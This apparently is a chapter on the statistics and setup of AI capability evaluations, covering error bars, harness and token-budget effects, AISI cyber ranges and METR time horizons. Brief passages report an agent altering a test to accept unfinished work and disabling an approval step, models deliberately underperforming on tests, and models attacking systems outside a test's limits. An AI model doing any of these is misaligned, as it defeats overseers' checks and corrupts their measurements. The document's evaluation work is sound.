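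Behavioural researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size they planned for, but in safety evaluations a missed effect is the more serious error. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) concerns studies of harmful uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it. It recommends at most a 5% chance of missing the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. It also rejects "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because a study that is too small may find no difference even when one exists. Jones and Bergen's rule for the Turing test had the same weakness. The 2026 paper instead recommends an equivalence test, in which researchers set a range of harmless effects beforehand and claim safety only if the data show that the uplift lies inside it, which is harder to show with a small study.

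### How precise AI test scores are

For a benchmark with n independent questions and a share s of correct answers, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). The running example's standard error of 3 points corresponds to a model that answers about half of 280 questions correctly. With 100 questions, it would be 5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI researchers to report the standard error with every score, which few did at the time. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A method for calculating 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

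This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed, and it fails on small tests. If a model gets every question wrong, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test results with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer et al. recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval (1927), which gives sensible results even near 0% and 100%. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval is also valid but tends to be wider than necessary.

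| Successes in 10 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 19% to 81% |
| 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 99.7% |

(The earlier bound of 26% for zero successes is lower than 31% because it puts the full 5% error allowance on one side.) In the first section's example, two models answered 81 and 75 of 100 laboratory questions correctly, against a cutoff of 80. Their Wilson intervals run from 72% to 87% and from 66% to 82%. Both intervals contain 80%, so neither score establishes whether the model's true accuracy is above or below the cutoff.

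Whether more attempts at the same questions would show if a model meets the cutoff depends on what the cutoff refers to. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for stating such assumptions explicitly. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. If the cutoff is 80% on these 100 questions, enough repeats will show whether the model meets it. If the 80% stands for laboratory knowledge in general, the tester also has to allow for chance in which questions were included.

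Miller shows how much of the error repeats can remove. With K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance within them averages 1/6. Averaging four answers per question halves the total variance, but even unlimited answers remove only two thirds of it. On a 100-question test, extra answers can therefore reduce the standard error from 5 percentage points to about 2.9, and reducing it further requires more questions.

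Benchmarks differ in how much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, but some questions were much harder than others, so adding new questions is more useful there. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so repeating questions is more useful.

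Software tasks show the same split between variance from the choice of tasks and variance between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in twelve set-ups on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten complete runs in each set-up. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst run of a set-up. One model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% in one set-up, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula for 500 independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single run. On those figures, about three quarters of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, which the spread between runs doesn't measure.

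*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that testers can't directly measure or reduce the error from the choice of questions when the set of questions is fixed. Researchers who compare two models can cancel much of this error by taking the difference in scores on each question, since hard questions tend to be hard for both models. They can't do this with a fixed cutoff such as 80%, because it has no scores for individual questions. A developer could regain this advantage by defining the cutoff as an earlier model's score on the same questions.

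All these formulas overstate precision when questions resemble one another. Miller found that for a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on school maths problems, using templates that each produced several versions of a problem. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in the second case as in the first, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, a model whose true score is 3 points below the cutoff would score above it 13% of the time on the first set and 37% on the second.

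By a formula from survey statistics, if each template supplies m problems and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a small pilot, so ten problems per template multiply the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Intervals widened accordingly contained the true score at least 93% of the time. The estimate of ρ has to come from outside the test, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary.

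### What more trials cannot fix

In the notation of the first section, a reading M(x, P) is m(x, P), the average for object x under protocol P, plus a random error. More trials bring the reading closer to m(x, P), but not to the average under another protocol. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 with a different harness, its average fell from 63.5% to 34.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With a cutoff of 50%, the model would have passed in all ten runs with the first harness and failed in all ten with the second.

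Testers can try to remove random error by setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, but this can also change the average score. It lowered the average for the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. A spread of 1.0 point between runs remained because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly repeatable either. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting.

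Testers can correct an error of this kind if they can measure it. Many use a second language model to judge the answers, and such judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge detects 90% of bad answers and wrongly marks 5% of good ones as bad. A model with a true failure rate of 10% will appear to fail 13.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05). Judging more answers does not remove this error. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates on answers with known labels, moves the cutoff to match, and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. In this example, a 10% limit on true failures becomes a 13.5% limit on judged failures, before allowing for that uncertainty.

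The guard-band formulas in the OIML guide likewise assume that the tester has corrected every significant known systematic error. If one remains, running more trials can make the verdict more likely to be wrong. Suppose the developer cares about a model's ability with a good harness, where it would score 50, but the model averages 45 with the harness used in the test. With a standard error of 3, the developer acts on scores of 45.1 or higher and misses the model about half the time. With nine times as many trials, the standard error falls to 1 and the guard band shrinks in proportion, so the developer acts only on scores of 48.4 or higher and misses the model more than 99.9% of the time.

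## How the test setup changes a model's score

Devstral-2 lost almost 29 points when Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same model with a different harness, the software around the model. The steps of a single attempt show how this software can affect the score so much.

### One attempt, from prompt to answer

Suppose a tester gives a model a spreadsheet of museum visitor numbers and asks which free museum lost the most visitors last year. The spreadsheet doesn't include entry prices, so the model has to look them up on the web.

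The harness first builds a prompt from the question, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as web search and a program that runs code. The model reads the prompt and produces text. If the text is a request to open a spreadsheet, the harness carries it out and captures the output. If the request contains a misplaced bracket, one harness may return an error message so that the model can try again, while another may end the attempt.

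The tools usually run in an isolated virtual machine. The tester chooses which software to install on it, how long a command may run and whether to connect it to the internet. Without a connection, even an excellent model can't find the entry prices.

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so after each step the harness sends it the record of the attempt so far. A long record may not fit into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, so the harness has to drop or summarise part of it. If the harness drops the oldest material first, a model that needs both visitor numbers and prices may lose the visitor numbers before it finds the prices.

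The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and the token budget is the number it may use in one attempt. A scorer then compares the submitted answer with the correct one. Unless the scorer gives partial credit, a model that runs out of budget just before submitting the right museum gets a zero, the same score as a model that never opened the spreadsheet.

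Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that someone has to make a choice at each of these steps, yet people usually publish scores with only the model's name. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, sort the choices into eight components of the harness: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, machine isolation, permissions, output checks, and retry and timeout handling. They don't count the material the agent works on, such as the program it has to repair, as part of the harness. This material is still part of the test protocol, because the tester has to choose it too.

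### Three harnesses, five models

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured how much the harness affects scores when the questions stay the same. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants whose questions take several steps and often require the web or an attached file. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. Five models each attempted every question three times with each of three harnesses. Starace registered the design and predictions before collecting data.

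The simplest harness was ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the same model writes a short plan, carries it out, and then judges the answer, either accepting it or sending it back. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan without access to any tools, then carries it out in a fresh call.

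The table shows the share of Level 2 attempts that each model got right. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's models, listed from least to most capable. A software fault ended many of their attempts early. The main figures count those attempts as wrong, and the figures in brackets leave them out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
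| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) | 20 (26) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) | 10 (22) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) | 14 (28) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 |

At a hypothetical cutoff of 72%, GPT-5.5 passes and Haiku fails with all three harnesses. Gemini fails with ReAct but passes with the other two. Opus fails with all three if interrupted attempts count as wrong, but passes with two if those attempts are excluded.

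The study's headline result, a 28-point gap for Opus, therefore depends on leaving out the interrupted attempts. These were interrupted when Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own published software could not read. The fault affected many attempts with the two planning harnesses but almost none with ReAct, so counting those attempts as wrong makes the planning harnesses look worse than they are. Leaving them out could also bias the scores, because the lost attempts may have been on unusually hard or easy questions. With the planner-actor-rater harness, Opus got 180 of 258 attempts right and lost 43 to the fault. The gap would be 14 points if it had failed all 43 and 31 points if it had got them all right.

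Another weakness is that the harnesses had different tools. ReAct came with a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the planning harnesses shared a web search and a text editor, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than the planning. The two planning harnesses, which had the same tools, differ by only 1 to 4 points for Opus, which could be chance. But they differ by 11 points for Gemini and by at least 20 for Haiku, so the way a harness organises the work can change the score considerably even when the tools stay the same. The cause matters little to a tester with a cutoff, because tools are part of the harness and the verdict changes either way.

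Starace also had to switch off the models' reasoning mode, in which they write out long working before they answer, because its cost was hard to predict. A model that plans on its own might gain less from a harness that makes it plan, so the gaps could differ for models as people normally use them. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished. The questions and answers are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

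Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness. On Level 1, the gap between harnesses does shrink, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, if interrupted attempts are left out. On Level 2, the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejects the prediction. The 95% intervals for the Haiku and Opus gaps overlap almost completely, so the data don't show that Opus is more sensitive than Haiku, but a tester can't count on the gap disappearing as models improve. The levels may differ partly because Opus scored above 80% on Level 1 with every harness, which left little room for a better harness to raise its score.

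The 6-point gap between GPT-5.5's best and worst harnesses may be entirely noise. The best of three scores is never below the worst, so random variation would produce a gap even if the harnesses were equally good. A direct comparison of the two harnesses gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 13 points for the difference.

No harness was best for every model. The planner-then-executor design gave Gemini its highest score and Haiku its lowest. Gemini with this design also had the lowest cost per correct Level 2 answer, at $0.23. Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater harness cost $1.20, partly because that figure includes the cost of interrupted attempts. ReAct used the most tool calls on Level 2, with 22 per attempt compared with 9 and 6 for the other two harnesses. After a tool returned an error, ReAct attempts were also the least likely to end in a correct answer. A rater that catches mistakes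 might explain this difference, but Starace didn't test that.

### One model on both sides of a cutoff

On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. With a cutoff of 50%, the model would fail with the standard harness and pass with Claude Code. The choice of harness changes the result only if the cutoff falls between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues take both figures from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a software vendor, and warn that public comparisons of this kind aren't controlled, because different teams built the harnesses and they differ in many ways at once. The six leading models on that leaderboard scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the standard harness, so the 9.5-point difference between Claude Opus 4.5's two scores is almost twice the 4.9-point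 difference between the first model and the sixth.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a shorter version of SWE-bench Verified, differ much more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests models under standardised conditions, ran several models with two harnesses, SWE-Agent and HAL Generalist. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with HAL Generalist, while GPT-5 Medium scored 46% and 12%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. With a cutoff of 50%, Sonnet passes with SWE-Agent and fails with HAL Generalist, while GPT-5 Medium fails with both. Changing the harness moved Sonnet's and GPT-5 Medium's scores by 34 points each, more than the 22 points between the two models with either harness.

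In a small controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues also tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness could not retry after an error or shorten the record. The improved harness could do both, and the full harness also checked the model's work at each step and could go back to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
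|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

If the cutoff is 60%, every model fails with the first two harnesses and passes with the third, so the verdict depends only on the harness.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. They don't claim that this ratio holds elsewhere, and it is unlikely to, because they chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and three harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They also report that two models swapped places in six of nine cases when the harness changed. Three of those six swaps involve a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200, so they are weak evidence. Every model's score also rises by 8.5 to 13 points from the first column to the last, which is much harder to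 attribute to chance.

Older comparisons collected by Gertler and colleagues include even larger ratios. On SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one coding harness and 12% with another. The comparison used 50 tasks, so the sixfold difference is between one solved task and six. Fitting a harness to the tasks can also raise a model's score. On the hard tasks of CORE-Bench, GPT-4o scored 6.7% with a general-purpose harness and 21.5% with one written for the benchmark.

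### Token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, long gave models 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter cybersecurity tasks. A model can use up this budget quickly. Suppose the record of an attempt grows by 1,000 tokens at each step and the model reads the whole record every time. After n steps it has read about 1,000 × n²/2 tokens, so it reaches 2.5 million after about 70 steps. A budget of 50 million tokens is twenty times as large but lasts for about 315 steps, only four and a half times as many. A harness that shortens the record makes the same budget last longer, so the effects of the harness and the budget are hard to separate.

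In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which concluded that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, gives results for a range of budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million. On two programming benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

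A larger token budget also raises a model's estimated time horizon. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's tests, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the newest models.

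| Invented cutoff | Model | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | one recent model | 40 minutes, fail | 4 hours, pass |
| 8 hours | newest models | 2 hours, fail | 14 hours, pass |

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because the models probably attempted no task that long. When AISI described this set of tasks in May 2026, the longest was 12 hours.

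Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers time horizons in particular, because a model's results on those tasks determine whether it has a long horizon. For each of 289 tasks, AISI compared the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens with the time a person would need. It found that the tokens required grow roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

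Running more attempts doesn't make up for giving each one too few tokens. A tester can use 25 million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 2.5 million each. Ten attempts help if the model sometimes solves the task quickly, but not if every successful attempt takes 10 million tokens.

The measured speed of progress also depends on the token budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI had estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the 2.5-million-token cap. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. That difference would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. A developer who plans safeguards from the slower trend would therefore expect models to reach a cutoff later than they do.

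Even with the cap, the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Without the cap, their success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The low budget kept the test usable for measuring trends but made it a worse measure of what the models could do.

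### Network ranges and Zero Energy

AISI also tests whether models can complete a whole cyberattack on a range, a simulated network built by experts. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who kept the 2.5-million-token cap from the shorter tasks would probably have recorded no successes for any model.

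Help Net Security reports that, with larger budgets, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the cutoff for The Last Ones were 5 successes in 10, Mythos Preview would pass and GPT-5.5 would fail. But ten attempts each are too few to show that one model is better, because if two models had equal success rates and nine successes between them, their results would still differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time.

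In December 2026 AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It took five months to build, and its designers strengthened its defences and didn't deliberately leave a way through them. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the method of the previous section, 12 successes in 12 runs put the true success rate under these conditions above 78% with 95% confidence.

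GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours, used a median of 73.1 million tokens and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. A cap of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they finished, unless the model had used fewer tokens under the cap.

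The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' ability on this range, because a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the models could have helped them finish faster or at lower cost, and the test can't measure any ability beyond a score of 100%.

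Several test conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company, so success rates against real companies could be lower. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows security features. The network had automatic protection, but nobody monitored it or responded to alarms. It was also small, with no real users or cloud services. AISI made a mistake in setting it up that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, though no passwords. This may have raised the success rate. AISI plans to test the next version from one starting point outside the network and one inside.

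Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his organisation commonly finds.

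### Why a score is usually a lower bound

For dangerous abilities, a tester usually wants to know the most that a model can do in the hands of a capable user. Let m(x, h, b) be the average score of model x with harness h and token budget b. The ability in question is then

A(x) = the largest value of m(x, h, b) over all the harnesses and budgets that such a user might have.

A(x) is the largest of these averages, so each average is a lower bound on it. Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro are therefore consistent. The first shows that the model can reach at least 45.9%, and the second that it can reach at least 55.4%. If c is a cutoff for A(x), an average above c shows that the model is above the cutoff, but an average below c doesn't show that the model is below it.

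However, a measured score can be higher than A(x) because of random error, cheating, answers seen in training, or a setup error like the one in Zero Energy.

Searching for the best harness can also inflate a score. If a tester tries three equally good harnesses, each with an independent standard error of 3 points, and reports only the best result, that result will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The usual remedy is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes avoiding leaks between tuning data and test data in its checklist for researchers.

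The protocol also shows that testers can greatly underestimate a model if they don't look for better ways to elicit its abilities. It describes elicitation as partly science and partly craft, and cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The methods include better prompts, extra tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly would score even lower.

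The highest score users can get from a model may rise after its release, because they keep improving harnesses. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used an automatic method to improve the harness for GPT-5.4, raising its score on a test of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. Suppose a developer had released the model because 69.7% was below a cutoff of 75%. The new harness would have raised the score above the cutoff without any change to the model itself, and the developer might not have tested it again.

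### Standard and best-effort setups

A tester can give every model the same harness, tools and budget, or try to get the best possible result from each one. The first method makes comparison easier because differences in harness, tools or budget can't cause a difference in scores.

A standard harness may suit one model better than another. In Starace's Level 2 results, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by 7 points with ReAct but lost by 4 with the planner-then-executor harness. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed harness as a valid way to compare models, provided readers treat the ranking as specific to that harness. Their alternative is to test several models with several harnesses and report how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. This requires at least two models and two harnesses.

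A best-effort setup comes closer to A(x), but nobody knows how close, because testers stop looking for improvements when they run out of time or ideas. They may also put more work into some models than others. Starace notes that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning harnesses for two of the models in its study of time horizons and did less for the rest. A higher score may then reflect a better model or more tuning.

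The best-effort setup is better for a capability threshold because the developer needs to know whether the model is dangerous, not how it ranks. The case for closed-cup flash-point tests is similar, since they imitate the conditions under which a liquid catches fire most easily. A standard score is still useful as a supplement because it shows how much the model has changed from its predecessor.

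How much effort testers should put into getting the best score from a model depends on who might misuse it. AISI points out that malicious users differ in skill, knowledge and access to computing power. A test of what an amateur could do might reasonably leave out a harness that takes experts a month to build, as long as nobody publishes one. But it should allow a budget of 73 million tokens, because an amateur could afford the $168 they cost.

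A tester can check whether the budget is large enough by raising it until the score stops rising. AISI is working on a way to define such minimum budgets, and now tests models at several budgets and reports the whole curve. METR (2026) similarly treats the score alone as good enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but says the measure has to account for spending if more of it brings large gains. The same check is harder for harnesses, because a tester can't increase them along a single scale.

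A developer who can't spend long searching for a better harness could act on scores below the cutoff, using a margin similar to a guard band. A guard band for random error can be calculated with a formula, but a margin for untried harnesses would have to be based on results from other models, and those vary. Starace's gaps between harnesses range from 3 to 28 points. With a cutoff of 72%, a margin of 28 points would flag any Level 2 score of 44% or more, and four of the five models score that high with every harness. A margin of 3 points would flag only scores of 69% or more, so it would have missed Opus with ReAct, which scored 56%.

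For some questions, evaluators need to test the setup that the public will use. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI measured how often its models attacked computers outside the limits of a cybersecurity test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when OpenAI replaced its research setup with the harness and instructions of its public products. OpenAI reported this about its own models and on a single test. The result is useful evidence about customers who use the product as intended, but it doesn't cover someone who steals the model and writes their own harness.

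### Disclosing the harness

Readers can't interpret a score without knowing the test setup. An international exercise in which AISI took part focused more on testing methods than on the models' results, because earlier rounds had shown that small changes in method can have large effects. Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score for an agent come with a "Harness Card" listing the tools, the limits on steps and tokens, the rules for retrying and for shortening the record, any checks on the model's work, and the points where a person must give approval. They want to make the differences between harnesses visible without prescribing a particular one.

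Gertler and colleagues propose a more detailed record, with a version number for each of their eight components. They also want the record to include changes made during a run, because some agents can now edit their own tools and settings. In their example, an agent changes a test so that it accepts unfinished work, gives a new tool permission to alter files, and then switches off the approval that the tool required. A description written at the start of the run would be wrong by the end. They find that laws in the European Union, Colorado and South Korea already require some documentation of AI systems, but none requires a common record of the harness.

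Even when a developer discloses that it used ReAct, readers can't calculate what the model would have scored with a planner. Starace recommends running at least one other harness, which takes little effort and shows whether the score changes much with the harness. For cyber tests, a complete public description of the setup could also help attackers, so testers may have to show some of it only to a regulator or an outside auditor.

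Zhang and colleagues also concede that disclosure may not stop people from choosing a harness to get the result they want. A company has a reason to choose the strongest harness it can find for a public leaderboard, but a weaker one for a capability threshold test, where a low score can spare it the cost of extra safeguards. A Harness Card would at least let an outsider see that a developer had given its model 2.5 million tokens for a task that other models finish only with 30 million.

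## How the scoring rule changes the verdict

A tester who has kept full records of a model's attempts can change the verdict by changing the scoring rule, without running the model again. The tester must decide how often the model has to succeed, whether a partial solution gets credit, and how to count a correct answer obtained by cheating. METR's time horizons depend on all these decisions, and METR has published enough detail to show how much they matter.

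### From successes to a time horizon

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR estimated the first time horizons, using 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

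METR got most of these times by paying professionals to do the tasks. It took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives less weight to very slow times than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks give a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs. METR turned these scores into successes and failures with a cutoff meant to represent human performance. A time horizon is therefore calculated from many threshold tests, one for each attempt.

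Finally, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives a model's chance of success on a task of any length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and METR chooses h and β to fit the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. With a larger β, the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

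For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes on this suite. The 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers fix the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. A rate of 50% means even odds, with a logarithm of 0. It takes 3.4 doublings to get from 27 minutes to 289, so the log-odds fall by 1.39 / 3.4 = 0.41 each time the task length doubles:

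log-odds of success = 0.41 × log₂(289 / t).

For a one-hour task, this gives a success rate of a little over 70%. Suppose a developer has set a cutoff at a time horizon of one hour:

| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Cutoff of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | pass |
| 80% | 27 minutes | fail |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | fail |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | fail |

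The last two rows are rough estimates extrapolated from the fitted curve. Kwa and colleagues don't think their data can support a confident estimate at 95%.

The required success rate can also change how models compare. At 50%, Opus 4.5 was well ahead of the next model in METR's table, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 173 minutes. The Decoder reports that at 80%, Opus 4.5 was about level with older models.

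Part of the reason may be the curve itself. METR fits only two numbers to each model, so successes on very long tasks can flatten the curve and pull down the estimate at 80%. Take an invented model with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Its 80% time horizon is 24 minutes. If its successor does better on long tasks, the fit might give a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.35, and the 80% time horizon would then be only 15 minutes. The successor may be no worse at 15-minute tasks than the old model was. (The fitting procedure also contained a mistake, which METR corrected in March 2026. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from before the correction.)

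### Why 50%?

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to that estimate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% a low and arbitrary bar. He thinks the main weakness of these models is unreliability, and that a graph based on 50% success can't show whether they have become more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the same model's 80% time horizon at 4 hours. If the cutoff were 8 hours, one working day, Mythos Preview would pass at 50% and fail at 80%.

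METR defends its choice in the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new estimates. Measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks. For example, if the scorer wrongly rejects every answer to 2 of 100 short tasks, no model can reach 99%. METR adds that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects similar trends at higher success rates.

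Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days at a 50% success rate and every 204 days at 80%. The similar trends are good evidence that progress is not an artefact of the 50% level. But a developer with a fixed cutoff needs to know when a model will reach it, and that date depends on the success rate required. In the same paper, 80% time horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% ones, or 2 to 2.6 doublings behind. At 207 days per doubling, models would reach the cutoff 14 to 18 months later if the developer required 80% success instead of 50%.

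The right success rate depends on how much a failure harms the person using the model. A company that lets a model run its payroll needs a rate far above 95%, while a criminal who can try again tomorrow may be content with one far below 50%.

### One success in k attempts

If a model succeeds in each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

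1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model needs only one success in ten attempts to pass, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of passing. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

| Success rate per attempt | At least 1 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 89% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

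A model with a 20% success rate nearly always passes if it needs one success and nearly always fails if it needs five. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, so it passes under the rule in the first column and fails under the other two.

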